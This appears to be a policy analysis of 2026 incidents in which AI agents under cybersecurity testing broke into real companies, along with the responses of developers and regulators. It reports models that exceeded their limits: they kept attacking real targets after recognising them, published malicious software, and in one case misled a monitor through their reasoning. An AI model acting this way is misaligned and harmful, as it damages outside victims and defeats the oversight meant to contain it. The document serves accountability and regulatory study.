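OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, stopped its hacking tests that day and had found three incidents by 24 July (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Irregular, a contractor, had built the tests. Claude was told in the instructions that it had no internet access, but it did, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed.

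Claude Opus 4.7's fictional target shared its name with a real company's web address. In four runs it attacked the real company and obtained passwords and several hundred rows of data. It carried on after recognising that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library of code. Fifteen systems ran it within about an hour, and the model used information from one of them to enter a security company's database. An unreleased research model broke into an unrelated company but stopped when it concluded that the company was real. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed anything.

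Anthropic's search had missed an incident from January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after failing to abort its task. The company found the incident in August while collecting records for METR, which was to investigate independently. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

In July Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", but by September it had concluded that the models were misaligned, because they interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and were willing to risk harm to complete a task. Researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the incident with clearer signs that its surroundings were real, and it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. The research model may have stopped by chance, since it continued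 in most of its reruns. In a simulated version of the problem, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80% of the time and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

Nearly seven weeks passed between the discovery of the first three incidents and the revised explanation of them. A single report due within 15 days, which California's law requires for the incidents it covers, would have contained the earlier explanation, which was milder and probably mistaken. A law would also have to require a follow-up report to obtain the revised one.

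Meta and Google gave much less detail. Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). The statement quoted by Willison (2026) attributes the incident to a misconfiguration by Irregular. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* reports that the model changed the victim's internal systems. Meta would not tell American public radio anything more about what its model had done (WUWM, 2026).

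In May, during a security test, Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems using passwords it had guessed or found online, and stopped each time it identified the company as real. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that the contractor Irregular told the developers concerned in late July. Google confirmed the incidents about seven weeks later, when the Wall Street Journal was about to publish them. Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026) relays an account in The Verge that Google had kept quiet because it did not consider the incidents misalignment. Google did contact the affected companies, but its reason for not telling anyone else is poor, because a misconfigured test can harm outsiders whatever the model's motives, and other developers were using the same contractor.

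Moving dangerous tests from companies to a public body would not by itself make them safe. The UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access and ran a fictional hacking scenario 122 times. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions that the institute had not allowed, some aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, according to a Reuters report on Euronext.

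### What the companies and authorities did

The developers acted first. Anthropic told its outside testers to confirm before every test that the agent can't reach the internet and that the problem has a solution. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic also asks them to phrase limits as orders ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims that may turn out to be false. A monitor must watch each run and end it if the agent goes beyond those limits. OpenAI began requiring monitoring of its stronger models whenever they use tools in training or tests. If a severe alert goes off, staff are expected to pause the work unless they show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. In late August, OpenAI's largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold.

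These measures are more specific than anything in the laws that applied to the companies, and a regulator could copy most of them. But the companies chose them after the damage, and could drop them as easily as they dropped earlier promises.

California did not treat the Hugging Face hack as reportable, but its attorney general is investigating it. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter about the Meta case that called for federal standards on testing, containment and disclosure. Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026) mentions a report that the White House might consider an independent regulator. The voluntary accord followed in September.

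The European Commission had better powers, but they took effect only after all the break-ins in the table had happened. The Commission could not enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models until 2 August, and the procedure for investigations and fines came into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both briefed them, according to Foo (2026).

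By early September the Commission had asked more than 30 AI companies about protection against theft, access for outside evaluators and the monitoring of models after release, according to Nemko's *EU AI Act enforcement focuses on model and infrastructure security*. OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about the hacks, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, Constantin (2026) reports from Euronews in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. A company that refuses a formal request or gives misleading answers can face a fine for that alone, a lawyer told The Next Web.

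According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commission was still assessing the replies in early December and was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which might open that month or in January. Four and a half months after OpenAI's announcement, the EU had obtained information but had not ordered any change. Italy's data protection authority had taken ten days to stop ChatGPT in 2023, though it was dealing with a product on sale and a law that clearly applied.

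### Does Europe's law cover a test that escapes?

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control and cyberattacks among the risks that the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to address. The Act is difficult to apply here because it exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, though this exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions.

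OpenAI has a fairly strong argument that the exemption applies to the model behind most of the attack, because it was a research prototype that the company never meant to release. The argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved but was not a pre-release model. The Commission told MLex (2026) that using a model internally might count as putting it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this gives companies too little certainty. He thinks legislators would have to update the Act if the exemption turns out to be that broad.

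Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argues that the Act can't have a "regulatory black hole" for an experimental agent that leaves a controlled environment. That is a sensible reading of the Act's purpose, since an agent attacking Hugging Face is operating in real conditions whatever its developer intended. The Commission could also avoid this dispute by judging the company's preparations instead of the agents' behaviour. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg the incidents might count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Lawyers contest that reading as well.

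Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, told MLex that the AI Office can't keep a model off the European market and that fines are the most it can impose. This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's power to order a recall. Scannell also doubted that a recall order would achieve much, and he has better grounds for that. OpenAI had never given customers its prototype, so there was nothing to recall. An order to stop the test would have been useful, but nobody outside OpenAI knew the test was running.

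### The lawsuit

OpenAI also faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in. Its own disclosures may help the plaintiffs because they suggest carelessness. The company has said that its staff saw warning signs in late May and that its monitors were not running on these tests. If California's law applies, OpenAI can't defend itself by arguing that the agents acted autonomously.

Proving a loss may be harder. Hugging Face had to repair its systems, but a user whose files the agents never opened may have suffered no damage that a court would recognise. A lawsuit can still expose internal documents that a voluntary report omits. But other companies may then decide it is safer to publish less, which is one reason to make disclosure compulsory.

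### Who can stop a developer?

The US government showed in June 2026 that it could quickly take a model away from its users. An executive order that month called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government would see leading models up to 30 days before release, and said it imposed no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) treats the result as licensing in practice.

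That reading seems right about the power but too generous about the system. A developer that needs a licence normally knows what it must do to get one. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026). So the government could impose a market ban, a consequence most AI laws lack, without a published test. Companies will obey such a power, but they can't prepare for it, and outsiders can't tell whether officials are using it for safety or for something else.

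It also had little to do with the break-ins. Withdrawing a model from customers doesn't stop its developer from testing it, and a review 30 days before release would not have covered a prototype that OpenAI did not plan to release.

Inside a company, control over information can matter as much as control over releases. OpenAI announced on 9 October that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they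 feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) gives both accounts.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing what the researchers shared. A developer needs to protect some information, such as security flaws that an attacker could use. But METR had investigated the Hugging Face incident, and outside investigators depend on employees willing to tell them what the official documents leave out. California's whistleblower protection would probably not settle the matter either, because it does not cover reports to outside testing organisations.

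### Would earlier rules have helped?

The table's judgement on each case is a guess about events that did not happen, so the last column matters as much as the one before it.

| Case | Earlier or stricter rule | Probable effect | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Meta and Google | Check before every test that the agent can't get online | Prevented the break-ins | Fairly high |
| OpenAI | The same check | No difference | Fairly high |
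| OpenAI | Monitor all internal tests and stop a run after a severe alert | Prevented the attack on Hugging Face or cut it short | Moderate |
| Google's delay | Publish any break-in within 15 days of learning of it | Revealed it about five weeks sooner | High, if Google had obeyed |
| UK government tests | Set explicit limits and monitor each run | Fewer forbidden actions | Low |
| Withdrawal of Anthropic's models | Publish the test a model must pass | A clearer decision, but no fewer break-ins | Moderate |
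| OpenAI's dismissals | Protect staff who talk to approved evaluators | Depends on what the researchers shared | Low |

The open internet connections are the easiest to judge, since an inspector can test for one in minutes. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been properly isolated. The rule would have to specify who checks for them, though. A person familiar with the matter told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. A larger fine alone would probably have achieved less, because nobody at the companies knew about the break-ins, so nobody was weighing the fine against what they might gain.

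OpenAI had tested its isolation, but its agents got past it through unknown flaws. Monitoring looks more promising. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That probably overstates how well the monitor would have worked, because the company improved it using the investigation's findings. Staff would also have had to understand the alert, and in July they repaired part of the problem without recognising the rest. One of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated.

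An earlier duty to report escapes might also have helped. If OpenAI had been required to report unauthorised internet access within 15 days, it would have reported the late-May discovery by about 10 June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. But the report would have prevented the attack only if somebody had understood it and ordered a pause.

These cases are a poor basis for estimating how often agents break into systems, because they came to light when a victim noticed, a company searched its records or a reporter called. A developer that keeps poor records will find fewer incidents to report. The list is also incomplete, even for OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that the company had described another escape the day before it announced its part in the Hugging Face attack. MLex mentions a later incident involving a German website.

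The cases are also not independent, because all eight break-ins at Anthropic, Meta and Google came from Irregular's tests. They are closer to one repeated mistake than to eight separate warnings about the industry. All the agents were told to hack something, which most office agents never are.

Public databases don't yet solve the problem. The OECD's incident monitor has two entries for the Meta case, with summaries written by AI. *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) classifies the case as harm to property, while *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) reports no damage. Anyone counting entries would count one incident as two and could not tell whether it did any harm.

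Anthropic's search comes closest to giving a rate. It first found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a tester who examined 3,000 runs would have had about an 88% chance of finding no harmful ones. The rate applies only to one company's tests, and four of the six runs attacked the same victim. A regulator could learn much more by requiring every developer to search its records the same way and report how many runs it searched and how many break-ins it found. The regulator could then compare developers that isolate and monitor their tests with those that don't, which would give some evidence of whether the precautions work.
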